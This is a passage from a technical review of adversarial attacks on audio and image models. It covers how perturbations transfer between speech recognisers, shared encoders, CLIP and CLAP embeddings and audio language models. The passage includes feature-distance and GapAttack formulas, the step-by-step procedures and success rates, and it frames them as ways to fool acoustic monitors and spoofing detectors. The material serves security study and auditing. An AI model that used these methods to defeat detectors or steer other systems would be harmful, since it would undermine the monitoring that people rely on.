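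These figures exaggerate the effect of the input format. Tian and colleagues label them averages, but the corresponding numbers for their combined attacks are identical to the results on the surrogate models. The 96% is therefore probably the success rate on the model that supplied the gradient. A fairer baseline is transfer to other waveform models. An attack built on one waveform model and one spectrogram model fooled four other ordinarily trained waveform models between 35% and 62% of the time. The 19% is still low compared with that range, but the drop is much smaller than the drop from 96%.

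A shared input format does not guarantee transfer either. In another test, the surrogates were two waveform models and a spectrogram transformer. The basic combined attack fooled the transformer 64% of the time, but it fooled a spectrogram ResNet that was not a surrogate only 31% of the time.

An attacker can narrow the gap by using gradients from both kinds of model, because the conversion from waveform to spectrogram is differentiable. When Tian and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the waveform model dominated the search. Adjusting the weights at every step raised the attack's success rate on the spectrogram surrogate from 74% to 90%. On four other ordinary spectrogram models, the rate rose by only 0.6 to 12.5 percentage points.

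This matters for the acoustic monitor, whose detector might be a lightweight model that reads the waveform while the event classifier reads a spectrogram. An attacker with access only to the detector would then craft the perturbation on the waveform, the less favourable format. But all the models in these tests had the same labels, so the figures don't measure how much a difference in task would further hinder the attack.

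### Why speech recognisers resist one another's attacks

Targeted attacks on one speech recogniser rarely work on another. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues investigated why in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. With DeepSpeech, the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they switched to a very small recogniser for the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with identical settings and crafted 4,050 adversarial recordings. They counted an attack as transferred only if a second copy output the word the attacker had chosen.

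The transfer rate was 42%. They then changed one component at a time:

- Replacing the hand-designed sound features with learned layers raised it to 60%.
- Replacing the recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, with a convolutional one raised it to 88%.
- Outputting one label for the whole clip, instead of a character for each short frame, raised it to 99%.
- Increasing the vocabulary from 9 words to 30 lowered it to 19%.
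- Using sequences of four numbers instead of one lowered it to 4%.

The last three results have a simple explanation. To force a chosen sentence, the attacker needs the second recogniser to make the right mistake in every frame, and a few slips spoil the result. (In the last two tests the five copies also agreed less often on clean recordings, which probably accounts for a small part of the fall.)

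A sound classifier lacks this protection because it gives one label per clip, usually from a short list, which is the condition that showed 99% transfer. That figure comes from near-identical copies doing the same task. An attacker who only wants a wrong label has an even easier task. The resistance of speech recognisers is therefore little reason to think an acoustic monitor is safe.

Abdullah and colleagues note that speaker verifiers also lack these barriers, and suggest putting a recogniser in front of the verifier to check that the caller says the right words. They reason that an attack crafted on a speaker model would fail at the recogniser, but this holds only if the attack has to change the transcript. An impostor who says the right words needs a perturbation that changes the apparent voice without changing the words. The results of Dar and colleagues concern the reverse case, in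 which the attacker crafts the perturbation on the recogniser. A perturbation that forces the right transcript could pass the text check, but the resulting drift in speaker identity might make the verifier reject the caller. That would hinder an impostor but help an attacker who wanted to lock out the real customer.

### When recognisers do share weaknesses

Transfer is very different when the two recognisers are related. Many organisations fine-tune a public model, which means they continue its training on their own data. Nafez and colleagues crafted untargeted perturbations using four public models and no queries to the targets, which were private versions of those models fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the length of the correct transcript, rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. In the mildest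 case, a Polish version of Whisper, it still reached 68.4%. The effect persisted after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. These targets were not strictly unseen, because the attacker knew which public model each one came from.

Attacks transfer much less between recognisers with separate origins. In *Time Shuffle*, Deng, Ye and colleagues ran a standard untargeted attack on one recogniser, wav2vec, and raised its word error rate from 2% to 144% (extra words can push the rate above 100%). The same recordings raised the error rates of two other recognisers only from 2% to 12% and from 3% to 16%. Self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from speech without transcripts, may make recognisers less resistant to targeted attacks. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) describes targeted examples that transfer between recognisers pretrained this way.

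Chen and colleagues attribute failed transfers to weakly crafted recordings. They cite an earlier attack that allowed for random noise during crafting and transferred from an open speech recogniser to a commercial one. If they are right, attackers can improve transfer by changing how they craft the perturbation, without finding a better surrogate model.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Its attack alters the features that a pretrained speech network extracts from a recording, rather than individual waveform samples, and then turns the altered features back into sound. With only the small version of Whisper as a surrogate, the attack produced word error rates of 53% on the large version of Whisper, 40% on a recogniser based on HuBERT and 42% on one based on wav2vec 2.0. On average, these rates were 26.6 percentage points higher than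 those of the best older attack. No single limit on perturbation size applies to all these attacks, so Liao and colleagues held them to the same minimum scores for sound quality.

The experiment included a control that removed the attack objective but kept the conversion to features and back. The word error rate was 6.6%, close to the clean level, so the conversion alone does not explain the errors. People who transcribed the attacked recordings had an error rate of 5.5%, so the words remained clear to a listener.

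Those features carry information about the speaker as well as the words, so an attack of this kind could plausibly also cause identity drift in a pipeline, though Liao and colleagues tested only recognisers.

### The untested case of a detector and a classifier

Deng and colleagues attacked nine models, three each for speech recognition, speaker verification and single-keyword spotting, and measured how well attacks transferred between models for the same task. In speaker verification, a standard attack cut the similarity between the clean and perturbed voice to 0.05 on the surrogate and to about 0.65 on the other two models. In keyword spotting, it caused errors on every clip with the surrogate and on 43% and 50% of clips with the other two. They did not test recordings crafted for one task on models for another, which would have been a much broader test across tasks.

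Another of their findings suggests that such a test would be worthwhile. When they cut clips into three pieces and shuffled the pieces, the keyword models kept at least 92% of their accuracy, and two of the three verifiers gave the shuffled voice a similarity of 0.98 or more to the original. Models for both tasks apparently rely on short, local patterns of sound, though not necessarily the same ones.

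None of the studies discussed here attacks an audio detector and then tests an unseen classifier that receives its clips, whether for city sounds, wildlife or drones. The speech results are an imperfect substitute because every model in those experiments received every recording. In the acoustic monitor, an attack that prevents detection leaves the classifier with no clips to score, so researchers have to measure the direct effect on the classifier using false alarms, failed attacks, or perturbed clips sent to it separately.

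When a spoofing detector screens audio before a speaker verifier, an impostor who gets a synthetic or replayed voice past the detector still needs the verifier to accept it. Identity drift of the kind that Dar and colleagues measured would work against this attacker, so a test that counted every change in the verifier's output as a success would overstate the danger.

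## Disturbing a shared encoder that unknown models rely on

Many organisations build speech and image systems by downloading a public encoder and training their own small model on its features. The small model stays private, but an attacker can download the same encoder. Disturbing the encoder's features may harm every model that depends on them, even if the attacker does not know what those models do.

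### The feature-distance attack

Most of the attacks described so far change a model's loss, which requires a complete model and a label. An encoder f produces only features, so the attacker maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed features instead:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \big\| f(x+\delta) - f(x) \big\|_2 \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The procedure is a variant of the iterated attack:

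1. Run the clean recording x through the encoder and store its features.
2. Add a little random noise to the recording. Without it the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, and the gradient gives no direction to move in.
3. Run the altered recording through the encoder and measure how far its features are from the stored ones.
4. Move every sample by a small step α in the direction that increases this distance, and clip the total change to the budget.
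5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, anywhere from a few times to several hundred.

Step 4 is the update rule:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} \| f(x_t) - f(x) \|_2\big)\Big)$$

Some versions minimise the cosine similarity between the two sets of features, which changes their direction and ignores their length.

As with other upstream errors, the harm from a change in the features also depends on how sensitive the downstream model is to it, which the attacker doesn't control. Even a large change does nothing to a model that is insensitive to changes in that direction, so the attacker is betting that a big enough change will affect most models.

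### Nine speech tasks on one encoder

Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, were the first to test this attack on speech. They froze two encoders, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which both learn from speech without transcripts, and trained small models on each encoder's features for nine tasks. Each model learned its own weighted mix of the encoder's layers. The attacker didn't know the weights or the task, and averaged all the layers.

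For each task they attacked 100 randomly chosen recordings and ran the experiment three times. Without an attack the systems made no errors on these recordings, except in diarisation (working out who speaks when), where the error rate was 2.5% with wav2vec 2.0 and 2.3% with HuBERT. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Known" means the attacker had the encoder, "surrogate" means the attacker used the other encoder instead, and "noise" means random noise about as strong as the attack.

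| Task | wav2vec 2.0: known | surrogate | noise | HuBERT: known | surrogate | noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (words) | 19.2 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 26.8 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Phoneme recognition | 28.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 18.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Keyword spotting | 34.3 | 9.0 | 1.3 | 35.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Intent of a command | 44.3 | 11.7 | 6.3 | 30.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Slot filling (characters) | 20.2 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 36.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
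| Speaker identification | 18.7 | 12.3 | 2.3 | 23.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Emotion recognition | 20.7 | 12.7 | 4.3 | 21.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Diarisation | 17.5 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| Speaker verification | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 0.3 |

When the attacker knew the encoder, performance on every task dropped far more than it did under noise. Intent accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 fell from 100% to 56%, but only to 94% under noise. This is cross-stage transfer in the strict sense because the attack did not use the downstream models, and the noise control shows that loudness does not explain the drop.

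The attack was much weaker when it used a surrogate encoder. With HuBERT as the surrogate, intent accuracy on wav2vec 2.0 was 88%, only five points below the accuracy under noise. With wav2vec 2.0 as the surrogate and HuBERT as the target, the attack caused about five intent errors in 300 attempts, compared with one from noise.

Switching to a surrogate weakened the attack less on speaker identification and emotion recognition than on word and intent recognition. On wav2vec 2.0, the surrogate attack caused over 60% as many errors as the direct attack on the first two tasks, but under 30% as many on the other two. The same ordering appears on HuBERT. Perhaps the two encoders represent voices more similarly than they represent words, though samples this small are only weak evidence for it.

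Wu and colleagues also asked five listeners to pick which of two clips matched a reference. Each listener judged 36 pairs, and they were right in 59% of the 180 judgements. Guessing would give 50%, and the result is a little better than luck would usually produce, so the perturbations were hard to hear but probably not inaudible.

### Why some tasks suffer more than others

Wu and colleagues don't explain the differences between tasks. A condition from Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, helps. It applies to a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder. Let r be the distance that the perturbation moves the features the classifier receives, and m the distance from the clean features to the nearest decision boundary, called the margin. If

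$$r < m$$

the answer cannot change. If the features move by 3 units, a keyword spotter whose nearest boundary is 5 units away is safe, while an emotion classifier with a boundary 2 units away may fail.

Measurements by Wu and colleagues are consistent with this. Noise moved the wav2vec 2.0 features by 30% of their length and caused a word error rate of 0.5%. The surrogate attack moved them by 58% and caused 5.5%, and the direct attack moved them by 81% and caused 19.2%. The surrogate attack thus moved the features about twice as far as noise did and caused more than ten times the error rate, as one would expect if most recordings start some distance from a boundary.

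Both sides of the inequality vary with the task. The margin depends on how well the task's classes separate in the features. How far the attack moves those features depends on which layers the downstream model uses, since an attack may shift some layers much more than others. An attacker who averages over all layers cannot favour those a particular task uses.

The direction of the movement also matters. The condition guarantees safety when r is below m, but a larger movement is harmless if it runs parallel to the boundary. Mousavi and colleagues attacked an encoder they had hardened against perturbations, first by pushing the features as far as possible and then by pushing them towards the nearest boundary. On all four tasks they tried, the first attack left between 8 and 16 percentage points more answers correct than the second. That attacker knew the layer weights, so one who knows only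 the encoder would probably lose more effectiveness.

Some of the variation comes from the scoring. Half of the verification trials paired recordings of different speakers, and a perturbation that scrambles the features will rarely cause a mistake on those pairs because it usually makes two voices look less alike. If all the errors on wav2vec 2.0 were wrongful rejections, the verifier rejected about 17% of the same-speaker pairs, twice the error rate in the table. Word error rates and intent accuracy aren't directly comparable either, because one misheard word in a long sentence barely raises the word error rate but can make the predicted intent wrong.

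### One perturbation for every picture

The main image experiments followed in 2023 and 2024, on encoders that are now old. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) took on the harder task of finding a single perturbation that works on every image. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a small generator network to produce it. The generator's loss rewards distance between clean and perturbed features, and changes to the image's fine texture. They added the second term because they found that features can move far and still stay in the region of the correct class.

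Zhou and colleagues tested 14 ways of pretraining an encoder, each on two datasets, and trained classifiers for four sets of images, including traffic signs. The attacker had the encoder but no access to its training data or the downstream task, and could change each pixel value by at most 10 brightness levels out of 255. Averaged over the downstream tasks and the attacker's choice of images, the attack success rate ranged from 61% to 88%, depending on the encoder. With a visible patch covering 3% of the image, the range was 78% to 95%.

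The attack also disrupted image retrieval, a task without class labels in which a system searches for pictures similar to a given one. On one dataset, precision fell from 63–81% to 22–25%. These tests didn't compare the attack with random noise of equal strength, so they don't separate the effect of crafting the perturbation from the effect of its size as cleanly as the speech experiment does.

### Fine-tuning the encoder rarely removes the effect

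So far the encoder has stayed frozen. If an organisation fine-tunes its copy, the weights will differ from the attacker's and the decision boundaries will move. A perturbed image that only just crossed a boundary before fine-tuning may be back on the correct side afterwards.

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of the same name designed for this case. It crafts a new perturbation for each image and works on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token. The attack minimises the average cosine similarity between clean and perturbed tokens. It starts with the first layer and stops there if the similarity falls below 0.25. Otherwise, it attacks the middle and deep layers together, picks the four layers whose tokens changed most, and attacks those again.

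This search matters because the weak layers depend on how the encoder was trained. They were the early layers in MAE (an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images), the middle layers in the DINO encoder, and the last layers in an encoder trained on labelled images.

Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned these three encoders on ten datasets in three ways: full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, and LoRA and AdaptFormer, which freeze the original weights and train small additions. With a budget of 10 levels out of 255, the average attack success rate was 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% after LoRA and 95.3% after AdaptFormer.

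These rates include images the models would have misclassified without an attack. But on the fully fine-tuned DINO models, the error rate was only 23% under an older attack with the same perturbation budget, which uses one perturbation for all images, compared with 88% under the new attack. Ordinary mistakes and the size of the perturbation therefore explain at most a small part of the result.

Full fine-tuning sometimes helped. On photographs of house numbers, the DINO models misclassified 37% of attacked images after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer, which is the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. With the other two encoders, however, error rates on the same dataset were still 84% and 90% after full fine-tuning. In a separate comparison on four datasets, the attack success rate was also lower on a large transformer (75%) than on a small one (93%).

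The attack also weakened models with quite different outputs. An object detector fine-tuned from the MAE encoder dropped from 51.5 to 35.6 on the standard precision score, although Zheng and colleagues perturbed only the upper-left part of each picture. A model that labels every pixel fell from 48.1 to 15.5 on its usual overlap score.

Zhou and colleagues likewise report that their universal perturbation still worked well after full fine-tuning. The attacks by Nafez and colleagues on privately fine-tuned speech recognisers also suggest that fine-tuning leaves models vulnerable. Fine-tuning a public encoder is not a reliable defence, especially with LoRA or a similar shortcut.

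### Speech encoders in 2026

Current speech systems often feed the encoder's output to a large language model. Many use a speech tokeniser, which encodes sound as features and may then round them to entries in a fixed codebook. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked this stage with T-SemAttack. The method lowers the cosine similarity between clean and perturbed features in three encoders at once (HuBERT, Whisper's encoder and S3Tokenizer). It also disturbs a simple hand-designed description of the sound, and penalises noise that a listener would easily hear.

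They then tested seven recognisers that had supplied no gradients, on English sentences read by one speaker.

| Recogniser | Clean | Random noise | T-SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR | 2.4% | 2.6% | 27.4% |
| VibeVoice-ASR | 2.2% | 2.7% | 63.6% |
| FireRed-ASR | 2.0% | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Fun-ASR | 1.9% | 2.5% | 43.7% |
| iFlytek (commercial) | 3.6% | 3.8% | 49.6% |
| Doubao (commercial) | 3.5% | 3.7% | 20.0% |
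| GPT-4o-mini-transcribe (commercial) | 2.2% | 6.7% | 46.1% |

The average word error rate was 41%, against 3.6% for noise slightly louder than the attack. This is a far stronger surrogate result than the one from 2021, but the attack used several surrogates, 500 steps and a large perturbation. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 16 decibels, so the perturbation had about three and a half times the amplitude that Nafez and colleagues allowed. Listeners rated the sound quality at 3.0 out of 5 and the clarity of the words at 4.3. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to café noise and don't claim that it is imperceptible.

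As a second, more informative control than random noise, Zhang and colleagues shifted the finished perturbation in time, which keeps its loudness and frequency mix but breaks its alignment with the speech. The word error rate on HuBERT was 193% with the original perturbation and 14% with the shifted one. Halving the original's amplitude still gave 59%. HuBERT was one of the surrogates, so these figures measure the effect of the crafting but not transfer to unseen models.

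Feature distance was a poor guide for comparing how vulnerable encoders are. At the last layer, the similarity between clean and perturbed features fell to 0.08 in HuBERT but only to 0.85 in Whisper, yet both recognisers had word error rates above 100%. A defender therefore can't assume that an encoder is safe just because its features change little.

Zhang and colleagues reused the intent task from 2021 and its collection of spoken commands. They trained a small language model on the features of several tokenisers, none of which had served as a surrogate. With StableToken, which was designed to resist noise, the model scored 96.7 on clean recordings, 95.4 under random noise and 35.0 under attack. With XY-Tokenizer, it scored 92.3, 87.8 and 23.1. But random noise did more damage than the attack for SNAC and DAC, two tokenisers designed mainly to compress sound. Their clean scores were below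 30, so their features carried little meaning even before the attack.

The attack also reduced how well three voice-cloning systems reproduced a speaker's identity. Given an attacked recording as the voice sample, they produced speech whose average similarity to the real speaker was 0.28, down from 0.74. This evidence is weaker than the recognition results because two of the three systems, CosyVoice and CosyVoice2, come from the same developers as S3Tokenizer, and there was no noise control.

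### Whisper encoders inside audio language models

Audio language models, which answer questions about sound, depend on an encoder in the same way. On the English sentences, T-SemAttack raised the word error rate of one such model, Qwen2-Audio, from 3% to 97%. But Qwen2-Audio contains a Whisper encoder, and Whisper was among the surrogates, so the attacker in effect had a copy of the encoder or a close relative of it. The 81% that Zhang and colleagues measured on Gemini 3 Flash with Chinese speech is better evidence of harm to an unseen system.

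The attack also worsened answers to questions about audio. On 100 test items, a language model acting as judge gave the answers of four audio language models an average score of 7.6 for clean inputs and 5.5 for attacked ones. The comparison had no random-noise condition, so some of the drop might come from the noise level alone.

The choice of surrogate still matters a great deal to how well an attack transfers. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained an attack using the transcription loss of wav2vec 2.0 and produced a word error rate of 36% on that model. The same perturbations gave 19% on HuBERT, but left the small version of Whisper within about 1.5 points of its normal 4%. Their attacker had to produce the perturbation before hearing the speech it would cover, which probably weakened the attack. Liao and colleagues showed with their feature attack that transfer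 from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT is possible.

Studies disagree on which encoder makes the better surrogate. Wu and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 than the other way round, while Xie and colleagues found the opposite. The two teams attacked different objectives, so an auditor would benefit from trying several surrogates.

All these encoders process speech. An acoustic monitor that listens for breaking glass would more likely use a network pretrained on everyday sounds, and there is little evidence about attacks on these networks. Hussain and colleagues shifted the features of one but didn't check its labels. If the monitor's detector and classifier shared an encoder, a feature-distance attack could disturb both, but the attacker couldn't choose whether the detector missed a sound or raised a false alarm. Choosing would take a different objective.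 *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) used one that pulls the features inside Qwen2-Audio towards those of a chosen command.

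## Steering unknown models through a shared encoder

A targeted attack on an encoder moves a recording's features to a place the attacker has chosen, rather than just away from where they were. If the attacker moves a siren's features to where the encoder normally puts birdsong, any model that uses those features may treat the siren as birdsong, whether the model labels sounds, searches an archive or writes captions.

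### Moving an input to a chosen meaning

Some encoders place several kinds of data in one embedding space. CLIP does this for images and text, and CLAP for sound and text. Both learn from matching pairs, such as a recording and its caption. Training pulls the two embeddings of a pair together and pushes mismatched embeddings apart, so a recording of barking ends up near the words "a dog barking". A developer can then classify sounds without training a classifier, by embedding a list of labels and picking the label whose embedding is nearest to the recording's, which is called zero-shot classification. Retrieval works the same way, with a gallery of items instead of labels.

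Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, turned this design against the encoder. The attacker picks a target, for instance a text, computes its embedding t, and solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ 1 - \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, t\big) \quad \text{with every } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

using the iterated attack. No downstream model appears in the formula. They tried it on 100 recordings with randomly assigned targets and two encoders, ImageBind and AudioCLIP. The table shows how often the target came first, in per cent.

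| Budget ε | ImageBind, labels | ImageBind, captions | AudioCLIP, labels | AudioCLIP, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13 | 1 | 93 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 48 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The perturbation budgets for the two encoders aren't comparable, because ImageBind takes a spectrogram and AudioCLIP takes a waveform. At ε = 0.05, the perturbed recordings had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 with their target label in ImageBind's space, compared with 0.11 between ordinary recordings and their correct label. An attacker can therefore make a recording match a chosen label far more closely than a genuine recording matches its own.

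The attacker still needs the right encoder or a closely related one. ImageBind extends a version of CLIP built on a transformer, and AudioCLIP extends one built on a ResNet. Images crafted on the transformer version received the attacker's chosen label from ImageBind 100% of the time and from AudioCLIP 1% of the time. Images crafted on both versions together succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. But the AudioCLIP result comes from a partly trained checkpoint, and the attack did not transfer to the finished model.

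The wording of the target text also matters. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image crafted to match "A photo of an elephant". It came first in a search for that exact phrase but fell far down the list for "A walking elephant". An attacker who doesn't know how a monitor words its labels has the same difficulty. The paper's own attack targets several likely wordings at once.

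### Ranking candidates and generating an answer

An adversarial image whose embedding only weakly matches the target can fool one downstream model but not another. In a version of the attack that queried ImageBind without using its weights, Zhang, Jha and colleagues stopped at an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with the target. Zero-shot classification returned the target label for 98% of the images, but an image generator using the same embeddings never produced a picture that a separate classifier assigned to the target class. When they allowed more queries, the cosine similarity rose to 0.37 and the generator's success rate to 38%, while classification stayed at 98%.

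Classification and retrieval rank a fixed list of candidates. If z is the embedding of the perturbed input and $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are the candidates' embeddings, the attack succeeds when

$$z \cdot t > z \cdot c_j \quad \text{for every candidate } c_j \text{ other than the target}$$

When candidates are ranked by cosine similarity, a score of 0.26 ranks first if every other candidate scores 0.25 or less. A captioner or image generator instead uses a trained decoder to convert the embedding itself into words or pixels, so parts of the embedding that cancel out in a ranking can still change the output.

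One such part is the modality gap. Encoders like CLIP keep all images in one region and all texts in another, even though training pulls matching images and texts together. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) trace this separation to the start of training, when images and texts form two tight, separate clusters. The training loss gets close to zero once each image is nearer to its own caption than to any other, which can happen while the clusters are still apart. They show that, under certain conditions, training first removes the variation along the line between the clusters and then stops moving anything along it. The remaining gap is perpendicular to the directions that distinguish one image or caption from another.

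This is why a ranking model can ignore the gap. Let $\hat g$ be the direction from images to texts, with length 1, and move z a distance s along it. The score of each candidate becomes

$$(z + s\hat g)\cdot c_j = z\cdot c_j + s\,(\hat g\cdot c_j)$$

If all the candidates are texts at the same position along $\hat g$, the last term is the same for each of them, so their order doesn't change. For example, with a position of 0.5 and s = −0.2, scores of 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.20 and 0.10. Rescaling z to length 1 afterwards also preserves the order, because it multiplies all the scores by the same positive number. Chowers and colleagues prove the equivalent result for moving the candidates, and note that the gap is only approximately perpendicular in real encoders. A decoder, however, receives a different input after the move and may well produce a different output.

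### GapAttack

*GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) uses the modality gap to attack generative models. The attacker has the encoder's weights and some ordinary images and texts, but not the encoder's training data. The attacker also doesn't know which downstream models use the encoder, what their weights are or what they output. The attacker estimates $\hat g$ by averaging the image embeddings and the text embeddings separately.

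An attack that only maximises the cosine with a text tends to drag the image's embedding across the gap, to where texts lie. GapAttack adds a term that discourages this:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \underbrace{z\cdot t}_{\text{match with the target}} + \lambda\,\underbrace{(t - z)\cdot \hat g}_{\text{distance behind the target along the gap}}, \qquad z = f(x+\delta)$$

All embeddings have length 1, so $z\cdot t$ is the cosine similarity between $z$ and $t$. Since $t$ is fixed, the attack is equivalent to maximising $z\cdot(t - \lambda\hat g)$, so it aims at the target text's embedding shifted a distance $\lambda$ towards the image embeddings. With $\lambda = 0$, it is the attack of Zhang, Jha and colleagues.

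Sawai and Zhou choose λ without running any downstream model:

1. Pick a trial value of λ, attack the images, and record each embedding when its cosine with the target first reaches 0.5.
2. Compare the average position of these embeddings along $\hat g$ with that of the clean images.
3. Find one λ that leaves the average too close to the texts and one that pushes it too far the other way, and interpolate between them.

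The result is the λ at which perturbed images have the same average position along the gap as clean images. It was 0.5 for OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP, and 0.4 for ImageBind. Clean images vary little along this direction (on OpenCLIP, their standard deviation was 5.3% of the distance between the two averages), so matching their average puts most perturbed images in the normal range.

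The main test used 350 photographs from ImageNet-V2, each with a target class chosen at random from 1,000. The downstream models were a zero-shot classifier and two captioners, which passed the OpenCLIP embedding to a small language model, GPT-2. One captioner was trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and the other on Conceptual Captions.

| Attack | Classification | COCO captioner | Conceptual Captions captioner |
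|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the target only | 100% | 44.0% | 55.7% |
| Extra term along a random direction | 99.7% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| GapAttack | 100% | 57.4% | 64.9% |

Classification had no room to improve, but captioning success rose by 13.4 and 9.2 percentage points. Using a random direction did worse than using no extra term, so the gain depends on using the modality gap. Across four captioning tests on three image collections, GapAttack beat the best of three earlier attacks by 1 to 9.2 points, where 1 point is one image in a group of 100.

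On ImageBind, Sawai and Zhou compared the attacks at equal cosines from 0.3 to 0.7. GapAttack did better at all five levels, by 2 to 11 points in captioning and 3 to 13 in image generation. At a cosine of 0.5, image generation succeeded 82% of the time with GapAttack, against 69% without the extra term.

### Why a closer match can do less

Matching the target more closely does not always increase downstream success. Without the extra term, captioning success on ImageBind rose from 22% at a cosine of 0.3 to 48% at 0.6, then fell to 45% at 0.7. That drop is only three images, but the embedding's position had a much larger effect in a test on OpenCLIP. With a negative λ, which pushes embeddings towards the texts, success fell to 36.0% on the COCO captioner and 38.6% on the other captioner. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1.0, which pushes embeddings further towards the images, lowered the peak success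 rate.

Sawai and Zhou also trained a captioner on text embeddings, and the image-side attack still succeeded more often, at 72.0% compared with 57.4%. This suggests that the other captioners' training on image embeddings, which could make them handle text-like ones badly, is not the only reason for the gap.

Another possible explanation is that the cosine measures more than meaning. It splits into two parts:

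$$z\cdot t = (z\cdot\hat g)(t\cdot\hat g) + z_\perp\cdot t_\perp$$

The first part of the cosine depends on position along the gap and is roughly the same for every text, so it carries almost no information about the chosen class. The second part comes from the directions perpendicular to the gap and carries the content. Suppose the target text is at 0.6 along the gap. An embedding at −0.3, among the images, gets −0.18 from the first part and needs 0.68 from the second to reach a cosine of 0.5. An embedding at +0.3 gets +0.18 and needs only 0.32. At equal cosines, GapAttack's embeddings may therefore contain more of the target's meaning, which would help a captioner trained on either image or text embeddings. Comparisons at equal cosines don't separate this effect from the effect of position itself.

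Neither explanation fits the retrieval results. When perturbed images were used to search an ImageBind gallery of 1,000 photographs, GapAttack beat the simpler attack at only three of nine cosine levels and lost at five. Sawai and Zhou point out that the correct photograph's rank depends on the other photographs in the gallery, and a good match with a text does not determine that rank.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The budget was 32 brightness levels out of 255, twice what Zhang, Jha and colleagues used for their main image results. A caption counted as a success if the target was among the ten best-matching classes out of 1,000. Captions of clean images met this standard about 2% of the time, so the attack clearly works, but some successful captions may not have named the target. For OpenCLIP, the researchers reported each attack at whichever cosine level worked best, which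 raises all those figures somewhat. Outside the main test, each group had only 100 images. The researchers attacked only images and used sound recordings just to estimate the gap in ImageBind.

### Steering unseen audio systems

Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026) provide the missing audio evidence in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*. They perturbed recordings using four public CLAP encoders at once and did not test any part of the attack on the target systems until it was finished. One attack, adapted from Adversarial Illusions, aimed at the text of the target label, and the other aimed at the average embedding of recordings from the target class. The perturbation budget was 0.0025, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 32 decibels on ESC-50, a set of everyday sounds in 50 classes. The table gives the share of ESC-50 recordings that received the chosen label.

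| System | Audio encoder | Text target | Audio target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft CLAP 2023 | Attacked directly | 89.5% | 90.8% |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | The same encoder, frozen | 0.1% | 26.5% |
| Pengi | Fine-tuned from a CLAP-style encoder | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | Its own CLAP-style encoder | 1.3% | 3.3% |

CLAP and Audio Flamingo 1 use the same encoder. CLAP ranks the labels, and the text-target attack steered it nine times out of ten. Audio Flamingo 1 passes the encoder's output to a language model. The same recordings almost never steered it, but it mislabelled 45% of those it had labelled correctly before the attack. Using audio as the target instead of text worked much better, as expected from GapAttack's results. But the audio-target attack also pushed the embedding away from the original class and randomly switched off parts of the encoders during crafting, so the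 choice of target may not explain the whole difference.

Attacks with text targets can steer some generative models. Under such an attack, captions from EnCLAP, a captioner with a frozen CLAP encoder, matched the attacker's text as closely as its ordinary captions matched correct descriptions, scoring 0.65 for similarity in meaning in both cases. ClapCap, which also has a frozen CLAP encoder, scored 0.20 under the same attack and 0.19 without one. So knowing that a system contains a public encoder is not enough to predict whether an attacker can steer it.

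An attacker who doesn't have to preserve a particular recording has more freedom. Torp and colleagues generated new sounds, such as a different gunshot, and guided the generation until CLAP classified them as the target class. These sounds steered Audio Flamingo 1 in 45% of cases, Pengi in 32% and Audio Flamingo 2 in 8%. Without the guidance, the rate was at most 1.6%. The sounds are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, since there is no original recording to compare them with. Torp and colleagues used other audio models, not human listeners, to check that the sounds still belonged to their original class.

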